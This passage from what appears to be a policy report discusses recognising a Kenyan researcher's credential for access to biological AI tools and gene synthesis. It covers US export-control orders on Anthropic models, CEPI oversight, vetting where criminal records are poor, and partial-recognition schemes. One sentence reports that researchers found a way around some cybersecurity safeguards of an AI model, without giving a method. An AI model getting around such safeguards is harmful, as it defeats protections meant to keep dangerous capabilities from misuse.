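In both precedents, recognition came more than four years after a legal framework or a working EU programme was in place. AI developers could move faster because they do not need a treaty to trust a foreign issuer. A developer could test the Kenyan registry and add it to its own list within months, if the law allowed the developer to serve the people the registry approved.

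### When export controls override a credential

An earlier section described a provider's decision as the overlap of what the issuer attested, what the researcher requested and what the provider allowed. The decision must also fall within what the law permits, which can change suddenly.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that it covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

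The concern was that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Njoroge could have had flawless biosafety paperwork and still lost access over a problem that had nothing to do with biology or with her. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

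The government did not publish the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says a US official confirmed it, and Fortune (2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Department. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The department regularly uses that law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for particular customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

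Secrecy makes it hard to design a credential that would satisfy such an order. US export rules usually treat permanent residents like citizens, but the public descriptions of this order don't make clear whether it did. An issuer that recorded nationality should therefore keep Njoroge's citizenship and residence as separate claims, which her wallet would disclose only if a provider was legally required to ask, though neither claim would restore her own access.

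Vetting may help a foreign researcher more when a government restricts access without banning foreigners outright. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A foreign researcher with a trusted credential might qualify under such a condition if the government accepted the credential's issuer.

The newest US controls concern computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 19 November 2026 formally rescinded an earlier control on the weights of the most capable AI models. The government had already said it would not enforce that control. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from restricted countries. Whether a licence is needed depends on where the customer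 or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) does not list Kenya among the restricted countries.

None of these November changes appears to stop a US developer from approving Njoroge. But the June order depended on a person's nationality and the November rule depends on where a company is headquartered, so a credential that records only one of these facts would not help with both.

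EU rules on dual-use exports cover Rift Valley fever virus and certain genes specific to it. The synthesis company may therefore need an export licence from its own government to ship her gene, even if it trusts her credential.

### Fair treatment where records are poor

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is building an AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to speed up vaccine development worldwide. CEPI plans stricter checks for users who want riskier data or tools. CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi on 3–4 March 2026. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context and respect equitable access, and wanted oversight to be representative, transparent and trusted.

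The same evidence can mean different things in different places. For instance, a personal email address is more suspicious from someone who claims to work at a large American university than from a researcher in a region where genuine scientists often use one. Representative oversight could mean having African scientists help write the criteria and decide appeals, since they are more likely to know which local institutions are real and how they approve projects.

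CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which partly conflicts with judging each case in context. A scheme could do both by fixing what an applicant must prove but accepting several kinds of proof. Njoroge would have to show that she works at her institute, and could do so with an institutional email address, a staff record or a call to the institute's published number. CEPI is still developing its governance, so it has no results to show whether this works.

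Providers have a security reason to ask more of applicants from countries whose records reveal fewer convictions. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a conviction that should disqualify them. If a country's records reveal 90% of such convictions, about one in 10,000 people who pass the check will have one. If the records reveal only 30%, about seven in 10,000 will. An additional check would have to catch six of those seven to make the two groups equally safe. If a provider ignored this difference, an impostor would have a reason to claim a history in the country with the worst records.

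But the additional check should depend on which records are missing, not on the applicant's nationality. Canada partly does this. It asks foreign nationals for police certificates from every place they have lived in the past five years, if the authorities there provide them. Canadians who have spent more than 90 days abroad on private travel or non-government business must also supply foreign certificates. A Canadian virologist returning from a year in Nairobi would therefore face much the same request as a Kenyan colleague.

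Refusing everyone from countries with weak records would also achieve less than it seems, because an attacker could download some potentially dangerous biological AI tools without a credential. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### Njoroge's two applications

The US developer and the European synthesis company could each recognise her Kenyan credential fully, partly or not at all:

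| | US language model | European gene order |
|---|---|---|
| **Full recognition** | The developer accepts the registry's findings, then applies its own terms and monitoring | The company accepts her identity, job and biosafety approval, then screens the sequence |
| **Partial recognition** | The developer accepts her identity and job, but calls a colleague who knows the project | The company also calls her biosafety officer, using a number from the institute's website |
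| **No recognition** | She applies from the beginning with whatever documents the developer requires | She sends the company her full file and waits for a new review |
| **Legal checks in every case** | Any US restriction on foreign users | An EU export licence, if the gene needs one |

Full recognition would save her the most time, but it would be premature while the Kenyan registry had no record of catching impostors. The same objection should apply to a new American registry. Refusing any recognition would mean repeating work that the Kenyan registry had done well.

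Partial recognition is the best starting point. If a complete review takes two hours and the additional call takes 30 minutes, the developer saves three quarters of the time. Carter and Butchello already suggest in their framework that developers contact someone at the applicant's institution who knows the project before allowing a download of the riskiest tools, so Kenyans need not be the only applicants who face this step.

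The developer should say in advance how the registry can earn full recognition. If the additional calls overturned none of the registry's first 300 approvals, the developer could be 95% confident that they would overturn no more than about 1% of similar approvals. It could then stop making the calls for online access but continue making them for downloads. If the calls exposed impostors, the registry would learn which of its checks had failed. Either way, the synthesis company should keep calling biosafety officers about genes from dangerous viruses, wherever the customer lives.
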